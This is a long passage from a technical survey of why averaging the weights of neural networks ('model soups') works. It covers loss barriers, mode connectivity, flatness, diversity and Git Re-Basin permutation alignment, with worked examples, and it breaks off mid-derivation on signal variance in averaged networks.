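where p_c and q_c are the probabilities that the two networks give to class c. It is 0 if the networks agree exactly. Pairs with a high divergence made bad soups, pairs with a very low one had little to gain, and the best soups lay in between.

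For a single pair this saves hardly any work, because making and testing the soup takes equally little computation. It saves more when there are many networks. To compare all 104, a researcher can run each network once on a set of images and calculate every divergence from the stored outputs, whereas testing the soup from every pair takes 5,356 runs.

In the branching experiment, however, the similarity of two copies did not predict the barrier between them. Frankle and colleagues counted the test images that two copies classified differently and found no relation to the barrier in unpruned networks. Copies that split at the start disagreed on roughly as many images as copies that split much later. The distance between the copies' weights did not predict the barrier either. It shrank steadily as the split moved later, with no visible change at the point where the barrier disappeared. Nagarajan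 and Kolter give another reason to distrust distance as a predictor. They trained two networks from the same random weights on different random samples of MNIST, and the networks ended further apart when the samples were larger.

The two studies do not directly conflict. Frankle and colleagues changed only the random order and distortion of the images, while the 104 ResNet-50 networks also differed in their optimizer settings, and KL divergence reflects confidence as well as the final answer. The evidence that KL divergence is useful comes from one architecture, one dataset and one original run. The 5,356 soups are also far from independent tests, since each network appears in 103 of them.

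The same data can be used to test whether good soups come from a shared basin. If networks A and B make a good soup, and so do B and C, then all three may lie in one basin, and A and C should make a good soup too. Ghyselincks and colleagues found that this held for most triples and call souping "moderately transitive". They take this result as evidence for the basin explanation.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the way the networks were made would produce the same pattern. Suppose a soup succeeds whenever its two ingredients share at least 50 passes, whatever the shape of the landscape. If A and B share at least 50 passes, and B and C do too, then all three branched off at pass 50 or later, so A and C must also share at least 50. A stronger test would use networks from several separate runs, where their shared history does not force this result. Low loss along the lines from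 A to B and from B to C also does not guarantee low loss along the line from A to C. In an L-shaped valley with B at the corner, the first two lines stay on the valley floor, but the line from A to C crosses higher ground.

Soups that improved more on ordinary test images also tended to improve more on corrupted ones, so for these networks a normal validation set was a reasonable guide to both kinds of improvement.

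### Curved paths

The branching experiment shows when the barrier disappears but doesn't explain why. One possible explanation is that the low-loss regions of the landscape are all connected. In 2018, two groups (Garipov et al. and Draxler et al.) found curved paths of low loss between networks trained from different random weights. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), training and test loss both stay about constant along these paths.

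Draxler and colleagues place a few intermediate networks on the straight line between two trained ones. They link neighbouring networks with imaginary springs and move each intermediate one at right angles to the path, in the direction that lowers its loss. Where the loss between two neighbours is still too high, they add another network there.

Two networks can be connected by a path of low loss and still have an average with high loss. For example, with two weights x and y, the loss (x² + y² − 1)² is 0 everywhere on the circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 0) are connected by a path of zero loss along this circle, but their average is (0, 0), where the loss is 1.

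Because curved paths also connect networks that share no starting point, they cannot explain why a shared one matters.

### Confinement by training noise

In practice, a training run stays in one region rather than wandering along the low-loss paths that connect so many solutions. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) argue in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that the noise in training keeps it there.

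Their simplest example is a loss of ½ · g(y) · x², where x and y are two weights and g(y) is always positive. The loss is 0 wherever x = 0, so the line x = 0 is the flat floor of a valley, and g(y) sets how steep the valley's walls are at each point along it. Without noise, a run that reaches the floor stops. With noise, x keeps jumping to either side of 0. Away from the floor the loss also depends on y, and it is lower where the walls are less steep. On average, this pushes the run along the valley with a strength proportional to

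−T · g′(y) / g(y)

where g′(y) is the rate at which the steepness changes and T is the amount of noise. To a first approximation, T grows with the learning rate and shrinks as the batches get larger. The run drifts towards the wider part of the valley although the floor is level.

To see whether real networks behave this way, Di Carlo and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and found curved paths between them with Draxler and colleagues' method. The loss along a path was often lower than at its ends, but the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side, increased sharply towards the middle. They then trained from points on the path, returning the network to the path after every 15 steps. The network drifted back to the nearer end, even when this raised the loss. It moved faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates,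 as the theory predicts.

When the network was not regularly returned to the path, however, it drifted off in other directions. The experiment shows that the push exists, but not how much it steers an ordinary training run. Di Carlo and colleagues also note that many low-loss paths connect any two networks and that their method might favour some of them.

They repeated the branching experiment with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a larger network on CIFAR-100, and measured curvature as well as loss along the straight lines. As the split moved later, the rise in loss shrank quickly, but a rise in curvature remained. They conclude that differences in loss decide which region a run enters early in training, and that noise has more influence on where it settles afterwards.

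The accompanying experiments confirm this theory's predictions about noise, but those predictions concern where a training run goes, not the loss of an averaged network. Two copies can have a curvature barrier between them and still make a good soup. The result also complicates the idea that averages do well because they lie in flat regions, since the loss curves more sharply in the middle of the line between two such copies than at its ends.

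### Mountainsides and ridges

*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) compares training to walking down a foggy mountain with a friend. If they separate near the top, they may go down opposite sides and end with the mountain between them. If they separate lower down, on the same side, they will probably end up in the same valley with at most a small ridge between them.

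They looked for this pattern in ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with splits after 0, 1, 2 and 15 passes. Frankle and colleagues found that the barrier in this network disappears at step 2,000, or about pass 5, so only the last split comes after it is gone. Networks that split at the start had a wide stretch of high error between them throughout training. After a split at pass 1 or 2, both copies improved together, but within 10 to 20 passes a lower ridge of error appeared between them and stayed to the end. After a split at pass 15, only a small bump remained.

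The barrier therefore exists long before training ends, which measurements on finished networks cannot show. Singh and colleagues also found that copies that split earlier end up at a wider angle to each other, and that the direction in which they differ settles sooner. They take both findings as support for their picture. With a lower learning rate, though, the angles were smaller even though the direction settled sooner, which does not obviously follow from their picture.

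All of this describes the landscape after the fact. Singh and colleagues also give a formula for the height of the barrier. At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero, so over short distances the loss depends only on the curvature. Let d be the difference between the weights of two finished networks, and let H_a and H_b be their Hessians, the matrices that give the curvature of the loss in every direction. The midpoint is a distance of d/2 from each network. Estimating its loss from both ends and averaging the two estimates gives

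barrier at the midpoint ≈ (1/8) · dᵀ · ½(H_a + H_b) · d

The barrier grows with the square of the distance between the networks and with the curvature of the loss along the line joining them. It is close to zero if the networks differ only along directions where the loss is flat, however far apart they are. This would explain how two ResNet-20 copies can be so far apart and still have no barrier.

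The formula holds only for short distances. For the one-weight loss (θ² − 1)², with minima at −1 and +1, the curvature at both minima is 8 and d is 2. The formula gives a barrier of 4, but the true barrier is 1. On real networks, Singh and colleagues found the predictions were roughly the right size even though the networks were far apart. The predictions were more accurate when only one layer at a time moved along the line, with the others fixed.

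Adding minima at −1.5 and +1.5 to the same one-weight loss gives (θ² − 1)²(θ² − 2.25)², which has ridges of different heights. The ridge between 1 and 1.5 is about 0.15 high, and the ridge between −1 and 1 is about 5.1 high. In the mountain picture, a late split might leave a low ridge like the one between 1 and 1.5.

The formula is of limited use for prediction because it needs both trained networks, and anyone who has them can average them and measure the barrier directly. Singh and colleagues list finding an early indicator of the final barrier as an open question. The formula also assumes that both networks have reached a minimum, so it never gives a negative barrier and cannot describe a soup that is better than its ingredients.

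### Directions that leave the outputs unchanged

We still need to explain why two copies of one run should differ mainly in flat directions. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) studies regions in which the weights can change a great deal while the network's outputs on a given dataset stay the same, or almost the same. In the simplest case, if a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₂ is 0 for every image in the dataset, w₂ can take any value without changing the output. Similarly, if a unit is switched off for some of the images, changes to its incoming weights that alter its input only on those images have no effect as long as it stays off.

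Lanzillotta and Hofmann define a flat ocean as a convex region of weight space where all networks give about the same outputs. Convex means that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Every mixture of two networks in the same flat ocean therefore gives about the same outputs, and the barrier between them is about zero. These regions can be large. In small networks trained on MNIST, they covered about 16% of the dimensions of the weight space and included almost all the directions in which the measured curvature was zero. In Singh and colleagues' formula, differences in those directions add nothing to the barrier.

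Lanzillotta and Hofmann tested whether siblings, meaning copies that split from the same run, share a flat region of low loss. They split fully connected and convolutional networks during training on MNIST and trained the copies until pass 500 through the data. The loss stayed low along the line between most siblings, but rose much more between networks trained independently. In the convolutional networks, siblings that split at pass 50 shared 60% of the directions in which changing a single layer leaves the outputs unchanged, and those that split at pass 250 shared 75%.

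Only part of the difference between siblings lies in these shared directions, however. Lanzillotta and Hofmann took the difference between two siblings' weights and kept only the part that lay in the flat directions of both. That part was 33% as long as the full difference in the fully connected networks and 44% as long in the convolutional ones, so most of the difference lay outside the shared directions. On test images, the outputs changed visibly along the line between siblings even where the loss and the error did not, so a low barrier does not mean that the function stays the same.

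The experiments also leave out the early part of training, where the branching experiment found the important change. The fully connected networks classified 99.9% of the training images correctly by pass 50, but the copies in the length measurement did not split until pass 350. MNIST is also the dataset on which small networks can be connected even if they share only their random starting weights. Lanzillotta and Hofmann call this part of their work preliminary.

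They also found that along the line between two siblings, most units stay switched on or off for the same images as in the finished networks. This is much less true for networks trained independently. If a shared start fixes early on which units respond to which images, that could link the branching experiment to the flat regions, but nobody has tested this yet.

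## Why an average can beat the networks it is made from

The greedy CLIP soup scored higher on ImageNet than any of the 72 networks that Wortsman and colleagues trained for it. The absence of a loss barrier between the networks cannot explain this, because it means only that the soup is about as good as its ingredients. For the soup to be better, the ingredients' errors must cancel. This is easiest to see when the loss is shaped like a bowl.

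### A quadratic bowl

Close to a minimum θ*, a smooth loss is approximately

L(θ) = L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

where H is the Hessian, or curvature matrix. A network's excess loss is its height above the bottom of the bowl, L(θ) − L(θ*). Training is random, so θ differs from run to run, and the expected excess loss is

½ ‖E[θ] − θ*‖²_H + ½ tr(H Cov θ)

Here E[θ] is the average of the weights over all possible runs, Cov θ describes how the runs scatter around that average, and ‖v‖²_H is short for vᵀHv. The first term is the error that all runs have in common. The second is the error due to scatter, and scatter in a steep direction adds more error than the same amount in a flat one. Averaging k independent runs divides the second term by k and leaves the first unchanged.

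Suppose a network has two weights, θ* is (0, 0), and the curvature is 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second, so H = diag(10, 1). An ingredient at (0.3, 0.5) has an excess loss of 0.575, and one at (−0.2, 0.7) has 0.445. Their average, (0.05, 0.6), has an excess loss of 0.1925, less than half that of the better ingredient. Almost all of the gain comes from the steep direction, where the two ingredients lie on opposite sides of the minimum. In the flat direction both are too high, and averaging cannot correct this shared error, which accounts for 0.18 of the remaining 0.1925.

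Averaging in the same bowl can also give a network that is worse than its best ingredient. Ingredients at (0, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1) have losses of 0.005 and 0.805, and their average has a loss of 0.205. This is about half the mean of the two losses but 41 times the loss of the better network. Convexity only guarantees that the average has a loss below the mean loss of its ingredients.

In a quadratic bowl, the average of two networks has a loss exactly ⅛ dᵀHd lower than the mean of their losses, where d is the difference between their weights and H is the Hessian of the loss. The average beats the better network if and only if this reduction is more than half the gap between the two losses. This happens in the first example, where the reduction is 0.3175 and half the gap is 0.065, but not in the second, where the reduction is 0.2 and half the gap is 0.4. Two networks are therefore good to average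 if their losses are similar and their weights are far apart in directions where the loss curves.

The term ⅛ dᵀHd also appears in Singh and colleagues' formula for the height of a barrier, but there it raises the loss because each network sits at its own minimum. In the bowl, the ingredients surround a single minimum, so moving them towards each other lowers the loss.

Nobody has proved that real soups behave like this. According to *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025), there is little theory about merging fully trained networks, and the known results for averaging along a single training run assume a convex loss.

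### Where real ingredients lie

Training noise is one reason a network might end up on the wall of a bowl instead of at the bottom. Izmailov and colleagues rely on a result by Mandt and colleagues: under strong simplifying assumptions, SGD with a constant learning rate draws its weights approximately from a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum. In many dimensions, almost every draw from a Gaussian lies at about the same distance from the centre. With a million weights that each have a standard deviation of 1, the distance is about 1,000. The average of 100 independent draws is only about 100 from the centre, which is closer than a single checkpoint would practically ever get.

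This picture suits stochastic weight averaging, where the learning rate stays high, better than it suits soups, because fine-tuning usually ends with a low learning rate and little noise. But the training loss and the test loss have their lowest points at different weights, so a network that has settled at a low training loss can still be on a wall of the test loss.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP twice from the same pre-trained weights and measured the error at many points on the plane through the pre-trained network and the two fine-tuned ones. On ImageNet and on the shifted test sets, the error formed a basin, and none of the three networks was at the basin's lowest point. The best network on the plane often lay between the two fine-tuned ones.

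They also measured the angle between the two changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, θ_1 − θ_0 and θ_2 − θ_0. For many pairs, they compared the soup's accuracy with the mean accuracy of its two ingredients, averaging over ImageNet and the five shifted sets. The soup's advantage was larger when the angle was closer to 90 degrees. Pairs trained with different learning rates or data augmentation had larger angles than pairs that differed only in seed.

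If the loss is bowl-shaped, a wider angle between the two changes in weights should give a larger reduction in loss. When both changes have length r and the curvature is h in every direction, ⅛ dᵀHd equals ½ h r² sin²(φ/2), where φ is the angle between them. The reduction is therefore twice as large at 90 degrees as at 60. But both this reduction and the advantage that Wortsman and colleagues plotted are measured against the mean performance of the two networks, so even with a wide angle, the average can be worse than the better network if the other is much worse.

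### Soups and ensembles

Another approach is to compare the soup with the output ensemble of the same networks. Ensembles of neural networks often have a lower error than their best member, so a soup that performs about as well as the ensemble should also beat that member. Wortsman and colleagues derived a formula for the difference between the soup and the ensemble.

They work with the logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives to each class before a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For a soup of two networks θ_a and θ_b, with a share 1 − α of the first and α of the second, the formula is

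L_soup − L_ens ≈ α(1−α)/2 · ( −d²L_soup/dα² + β² E_x Var_Y[Δf_Y(x)] )

A negative result means the soup is better. The factor in front is ⅛ for an equal mixture and zero at either end of the line, where the soup and the ensemble are the same network.

The term d²L_soup/dα² is the curvature of the loss along the line between the ingredients. It favors the soup when it is positive, meaning the loss curves upward along the line, and the ensemble when it is negative.

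In the other term, Δf(x) is the difference between the two networks' logits for x, and β scales the logits so that the soup is well calibrated. Var_Y is the variance of Δf over the classes, weighted by the probabilities that the soup gives them, and E_x is the average over inputs. This term is never negative, so it always favors the ensemble. It is small when the two networks give similar logits or when the soup is confident. Suppose there are two classes, β is 1, and the networks' logits differ by +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The variance is 1 if the soup gives each class a probability of 50%, but about 0.04 if it gives one of them 99%.

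Wortsman and colleagues assume that the logits are roughly quadratic along the line, so the ensemble's logits differ from the soup's by α(1−α)/2 times their second derivative. Multiplying this difference by the slope of the loss with respect to the logits gives the difference in loss, which by the chain rule is the curvature of the loss along the line minus the variance term.

If the logits were exactly linear in the weights, the soup and the ensemble would be identical, and the two terms would cancel. The loss along the line would still be convex, because the cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so convexity alone does not make a soup better than an ensemble. For that, the loss has to curve upwards more than the cross-entropy alone would make it.

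Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP networks. The networks in some pairs differed in learning rate, augmentation or seed, while other pairs consisted of a fine-tuned network and the original one. They evaluated each pair at 11 values of α on ImageNet and the five shifted sets. When they excluded the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, the prediction correlated strongly with the measured difference in both loss and error, and usually had the right sign for the loss. The prediction was far less accurate with β fixed at 1.

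The greedy recipe often rejects networks trained at the highest learning rate, so the formula works mainly where soups already work. The formula also needs the curvature of the loss along the line between the networks, and measuring that requires testing several mixtures. It is therefore more useful for explaining why a soup is good than for predicting whether one will be.

The learning rate also affects how closely a soup's accuracy matches an ensemble's. Wortsman and colleagues took random pairs of networks from the sweep of 72 and compared each pair's soup with its ensemble. At low learning rates, soups and ensembles were about equally accurate, but neither was very good. At moderate rates both did well, and at high rates the ensemble was better. Ensembles were usually slightly better on ImageNet and soups on shifted data, so a soup must do more than approximate an ensemble with less compute.

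### Averaging hidden features

The formula concerns the final outputs. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, looked at what averaging does inside the network. They call the outputs of all the units in a layer its features, and write them as f^(ℓ)(θ) for layer ℓ. Two networks have layerwise linear feature connectivity if, for every layer and every α between 0 and 1,

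c · f^(ℓ)(αθ_a + (1−α)θ_b) = α f^(ℓ)(θ_a) + (1−α) f^(ℓ)(θ_b)

for some positive number c. Averaging the weights then gives the same features as running both networks and averaging their features, apart from the scale.

They tested this on several kinds of image classifier, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Some pairs of networks were copies that split from one training run, and others were independent networks whose units had been reordered. Where there was no barrier between two networks, the soup's features pointed in almost the same direction as the average of the two networks' features in nearly every layer. The two networks' features clearly differed from each other, so the match was not just the result of averaging identical features. The match was much worse for independent networks with a barrier between them.

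If the property holds in the output layer, a soup of two networks can be wrong only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, because when both give the correct class the highest score, so does the average of their scores. If each network has an error of at most ε, the soup therefore has an error of at most 2ε. For two networks with an error of 5%, that limit is 10%, so the soup could still be worse than either network. Any improvement has to come, as in an ensemble, from images where one network's correct answer outweighs the other's mistake.

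Zhou and colleagues traced the property to two conditions. One concerns the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If a unit's input is 3 in one network and 1 in the other, the average input is 2, and so is the average output. If the inputs are 3 and −1, the outputs are 3 and 0, which average 1.5, but applying ReLU to the average input gives 1. Averaging the inputs gives the same result as averaging the outputs only when the unit is on in both networks or off in both. This fits Lanzillotta and Hofmann's observation that most units stay on or off for the same images along the line between two copies of one run.

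The other condition concerns the product of weights and features. Let W_a and W_b be the two networks' weights in one layer, and H_a and H_b the features that enter it. A soup multiplies averaged weights by averaged features:

½(W_a + W_b) · ½(H_a + H_b) = ¼(W_aH_a + W_bH_b + W_aH_b + W_bH_a)

Multiplying the averaged weights by the averaged features gives ¼(W_a + W_b)(H_a + H_b). This equals the average of the two networks' own products, ½(W_aH_a + W_bH_b), if the mixed products W_aH_b and W_bH_a have the same sum as W_aH_a and W_bH_b. Zhou and colleagues call this condition commutativity, and it is equivalent to (W_a − W_b)(H_a − H_b) = 0. The networks can differ in both weights and features, as long as the difference in weights multiplied by the difference in features is zero.

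They proved that the two conditions together give the property with c = 1, and found that both hold approximately in the networks without a barrier. The proof applies only when the conditions hold exactly, but c was usually close to 1 in practice. It is still unclear why training from a shared starting point leads to networks that meet the conditions.

### Variance and diversity

If a soup gains for the same reason as an ensemble, then its ingredients should make different mistakes. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turned this idea into a formula. They consider M networks from training runs that all follow the same random procedure, and measure the squared error on test data that may differ from the training data. The expected error of the soup is

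E[ bias² + (1/M) · var + ((M−1)/M) · cov ] + O(Δ̄²)

The bias is the difference between the correct answer and the average prediction over all possible runs. The variance, var, measures how much one run's prediction differs from that average. The covariance, cov, measures how much two runs' predictions deviate from it in the same direction on the same input. The last part, called locality, is the extra error from averaging weights instead of outputs. It grows with the square of the distance between the ingredients and their average.

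If the variance is 4 and the covariance is 1, a soup of two networks has a variance of 2.5, compared with 4 for a single network. With ten networks the variance falls to 1.3, and it can never fall below 1. If all runs gave identical predictions, the covariance would also be 4, and averaging would gain nothing. As in the bowl, averaging reduces the scatter but not the shared error, though the scatter here is in the predictions rather than the weights.

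Diversity and locality conflict, because networks that make different predictions tend to have different weights. In practice, Ramé and colleagues required only that there be no loss barrier between the networks, and did not try to keep their weights close. To avoid a barrier, they started all the networks from the same pre-trained weights and used a moderate range of training settings.

Their analysis also predicts that, under distribution shift, soups should help most when the test images look different from the training images but the correct answers follow the same rule, for example with drawings instead of photographs. Under simplifying assumptions that suit very wide networks, they proved that the variance grows as the test images move away from the training images, because the training data constrain the predictions less there. Averaging reduces this variance.

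In other cases, the relationship between inputs and labels changes. In ColoredMNIST, a version of MNIST, a digit's color correlates with its label in training, but the correlation is reversed in the test data. Every run learns to use the color, so the runs share the resulting error, which counts as bias. Averaging failed on this dataset, as the formula predicts.

One test of the role of diversity used OfficeHome, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles. The networks were trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, artistic images. The gain of a soup over the mean accuracy of its ingredients rose with the diversity of their errors, and rose more steeply with more ingredients. Networks from separate runs were more diverse than checkpoints from one run. With 60 networks to draw on, soups from separate runs gradually became more accurate than soups from a single run as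 ingredients were added. With an extreme range of training settings, or with different random starting weights for the final layer, soups could do worse than their ingredients.

On DomainBed, a benchmark of five such collections, using separate runs gave a modest benefit. The best network from a sweep of 20 runs scored 65.6% on average, a moving average along a single run scored 67.1%, and a uniform soup of all 20 runs scored 67.6%. The moving average therefore achieved three-quarters of the soup's gain with only one run. A soup of 60 runs, which also trained on different splits of the data, reached 68.0%. Mixing training objectives also helped a little. On the artistic images, soups that each used one of three objectives scored between 67.3% and 67.8%, and a soup that combined all three scored 68.4%.

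Diversity is no use if the weights cannot be averaged. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Weight-Averaged Model-merging*, combined ten networks of the VGG19 architecture on each of seven image datasets:

| Dataset | Mean of the ten networks | Uniform soup | Greedy soup | Output ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.37 | 92.90 | 92.62 | 93.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.34 | 69.63 | 70.25 | 75.36 |
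| TinyImageNet | 59.90 | 62.31 | 61.95 | 63.28 |
| CelebA (faces) | 92.91 | 53.19 | 93.06 | 93.44 |
| PathMNIST (tissue) | 90.04 | 32.42 | 88.48 | 92.95 |
| DermaMNIST (skin) | 74.17 | 68.18 | 74.16 | 75.76 |
| ChestXRay | 80.66 | 79.29 | 80.43 | 81.77 |

The ensemble beat the average network on all seven datasets, so the networks' errors were diverse enough to be worth combining. The uniform soup beat the average network on only two, and its performance collapsed on CelebA and PathMNIST. Even the greedy soup beat the average network on only three, and that is much easier than beating the best network. The gap between soup and ensemble was even larger for vision transformers, the type of network used in CLIP ViT-B/32.

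### Smaller weights

Wang and colleagues propose instead that averaging helps because it acts as regularization, the general name for methods that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. The largest weight in a soup is never larger than the largest weight in its ingredients. If the weights of two networks are independent and have the same variance, averaging halves the variance.

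However, networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights are far from independent. If their weights have a correlation of 0.99, averaging two of them lowers the variance by only 0.5%. The main experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary networks, because Wang and colleagues multiplied all the weights by a constant before combining the networks. The ensemble was usually slightly better up to a factor of 50, and the soup was better at a factor of 90. This shows that soups tolerate an artificial distortion, but not that smaller weights make them more accurate.

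They also propose that weights work as templates. In a simple linear classifier, the weights for one class can be rearranged into a picture, and on CIFAR-100 this picture resembles the average photo of the class. When they averaged the weights for "bicycle" and "bottle", the resulting picture showed wheels and an upright bottle, both fainter than before. This illustrates how an average can keep something from both ingredients, but it doesn't explain why the mixture should be better than either.

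### The dispute over flatness

The most common explanation for the gains is that an average lies in a flatter part of the loss landscape. Izmailov and colleagues argued this for stochastic weight averaging in 2018, on the grounds that the surfaces of the training loss and the test error have similar shapes but are slightly shifted relative to each other. Where the curvature is h, a shift of s raises the loss of a network at the training minimum by ½hs². With a shift of 0.2, the increase is 0.2 if the curvature is 10 and 0.02 if it is 1. The loss of a network in a flat region therefore rises less between training data and test data.

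Their measurements fit this account. When they moved the weights in ten random directions, the loss and test error rose more slowly around the averaged network than around an ordinary one. On the line between the two, the ordinary network lay near the edge of a wide flat region, where the loss starts to rise steeply, while the average lay further inside. The average had a slightly higher training loss but a lower test error, as expected if the test surface is shifted relative to the training surface. In 2026, Buades and Lisani still described this explanation as the common intuition.

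But flatness is hard to measure, because the curvature of the loss can change greatly without any change in the function the network computes. For a network with two weights that outputs a·b·x, suppose the loss is (ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give the output x and a loss of 0, but the curvatures along a and b add up to 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. According to *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Frechet Averages* (2026), such symmetries between weight settings invalidate simple measures of flatness. Izmailov and colleagues were aware of the problem, and cite a 2017 argument by Dinh and colleagues that no known definition of sharpness can explain generalization on its own.

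Ramé and colleagues object that flatness cannot explain the gains on shifted data. The flatness explanation rests on a theory by Cha and colleagues, which gives an upper limit on the error on shifted data. The limit is a sum that includes the distance between the training data and the shifted data, and the highest training loss near the network's weights. Flatness lowers the second term by the same amount however large the shift is, and does not affect the first. This is a weakness in the theory, but flatness may still help, because the actual error need not rise and fall with the limit.

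Their experimental objection is stronger. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat regions directly, so it should do at least as well as averaging if flatness is what matters. On OfficeHome, Ramé and colleagues found that SAM reached regions about as flat as a moving average of the weights did, but with lower accuracy on the artistic images. Cha and colleagues had found the same pattern in the average over the five DomainBed collections, though not in every one of them:

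| Average accuracy on DomainBed (%) | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| Weights averaged along the run | 66.9 | 65.5 |

SAM helped a single network but made the averaged network worse, even though combining SAM with averaging gave the flattest regions on OfficeHome. Soups of separate runs showed a smaller drop, from 67.3% to 66.7% for 20 networks on the artistic images. Ramé and colleagues attribute these drops to lower diversity, since checkpoints from a SAM run made more similar errors than checkpoints from an ordinary run. These results show that flatness is not enough, though it may still play a part. Ramé and colleagues' measure of flatness, the sum of the curvatures, has the same rescaling problem.

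Part of the disagreement arises because flatness around the average and flatness between the ingredients have opposite effects. In the bowl, the soup's loss is lower than the ingredients' mean loss by ⅛ dᵀHd, which is zero if the loss is flat along the line between them. A flat region around the soup may make it more robust, but the gain from averaging comes from curvature between the ingredients.

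### A test with training noise

Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?*, varied the training settings and measured how much accuracy averaging added. They combine the settings into one number, the effective noise scale:

S = η / (B(1 − μ))

Here η is the learning rate, B is the batch size (the number of examples in a batch), and μ is the momentum, which sets how much of each step carries over into the next. A larger S means noisier training. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves S unchanged.

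They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, split each run into copies and averaged pairs of copies. The gains showed no clear pattern when plotted against the learning rate or the batch size alone, but the curves lined up when plotted against S. As noise increased, the gain rose from a small value to a peak and then fell. Networks trained at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.2 both scored about 75% on their own, but averaging added 0.2 points at the lower rate and 1.2 points at the higher one. The copies from noisier runs also had less similar features in the layer before the output, as the diversity explanation predicts.

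Flatter networks did not consistently gain more from averaging. Zhang and colleagues measured flatness by scaling the change that training had made to the weights up and down and recording how quickly accuracy fell. Among networks fine-tuned from pre-trained weights, those trained at higher learning rates were flatter and gained more from averaging. But among networks that branched from a run on the same dataset, those trained at higher rates were sharper. When they fine-tuned a CLIP network on satellite images, the lowest learning rate led to a flatter region than the highest but only a quarter of the gain.

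This favors diversity over flatness as the explanation, but the experiments cannot isolate the cause because noise changes the distance between the copies, their features and the curvature together. The experiments also show that a larger gain does not always mean a better soup. In the CLIP experiment, the gain rose almost linearly with the learning rate and was largest at 10⁻⁴, but the individual networks were worst at that rate, and the best soup came from networks trained at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

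## Networks trained from different random starting points

In the bowl picture, the ingredients lie around one minimum. Networks that start from different random weights almost never share a minimum, partly because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Researchers have therefore tried alignment, which means rewriting one network into an equivalent form that matches the other before averaging them.

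### Reordering hidden units

Take a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU units and one output. Each unit multiplies x by its incoming weight and replaces a negative result with 0. The output is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. With incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, −1), the network computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

For x = 3 the units give 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −3 they give 0 and 3, and the output is −3.

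Listing the same two units in the opposite order changes both the incoming and outgoing weights to (−1, 1), and the network still computes x. But the average of the two networks has four weights of 0, so it returns 0 for every input. Swapping the second network's units back before averaging gives the original network.

This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry. A layer of n units has n! possible orders, which is 24 for four units and a number with 1,167 digits for 512 units. Nothing in training forces two runs with different random starting weights to end with their units in the same order.

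Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that these reorderings account for the barriers between separately trained networks. They proposed that if the networks' layers have enough units, with high probability some reordering of one network brings the barrier between the two to about zero. The many low regions that training finds would then mostly be copies of one basin. The conjecture doesn't give a way to find the right order. It also concerns only the barrier, so even if true, it implies only that averaging does no harm.

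### Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth and colleagues proposed three ways to find a good order in *Git Re-Basin*. One compares the units' outputs on real data, and another trains the ordering to lower the loss at the midpoint. The best known, weight matching, uses no data at all. It looks for the reordering of network B that brings its weights as close as possible to those of network A:

1. Pick a hidden layer and keep the order of all the other layers fixed.
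2. For every unit in that layer of A and every unit in the same layer of B, multiply their incoming weights position by position and add up the products. Do the same with the outgoing weights. The total is the similarity of the two units.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of A's units with B's units that has the highest total similarity. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly in a time that grows with the cube of the number of units.
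4. Reorder B's units to follow the pairing, and move their incoming and outgoing weights with them.
5. Go on to another layer, and repeat until no layer changes.

The pairing with the highest similarity also has the smallest distance, because the squared distance between weight lists a and b is ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b, and reordering b changes only the last term.

Suppose A is the network above, whose two units have incoming and outgoing weights of (1, 1) and (−1, −1). B's units have weights (−0.9, −1.1) and (1.2, 0.8), so B also computes roughly x. In the given order, both similarities are −2, for a total of −4. Swapping B's units raises the total to 4, so the algorithm swaps them. Averaging without the swap gives a network that returns −0.0125x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. After the swap, the average returns 0.99x for positive inputs and 0.9975x for negative ones. This is more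 accurate than B, which returns 0.96x and 0.99x, but less accurate than A, which returns exactly x.

In a deep network, the best order for the units in one layer depends on the order in neighbouring layers, because each weight matrix connects two layers. Weight matching reorders one layer at a time, so it can stop at an ordering that is not the best for the whole network.

With this method, Ainsworth and colleagues brought the barrier between independently trained networks close to zero, but only when the networks were very wide. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, VGG-16 had to be 4 times its standard width and ResNet-20 had to be 32 times. The number of weights grows with roughly the square of the width, so the widened ResNet-20 has about 280 million weights instead of 274,000. The usual explanation was that a wider layer has more possible orders of its neurons, and so a better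 chance that one of them fits.

### Signals that fade inside the averaged network

Even after reordering, matched units are similar rather than identical, and this weakens the signals in the averaged network. In the first layer, the input to an averaged unit is exactly the average of the inputs to the two matched units. If both inputs have variance σ² across images and their correlation is ρ, the average has variance

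σ² (1 + ρ) / 2

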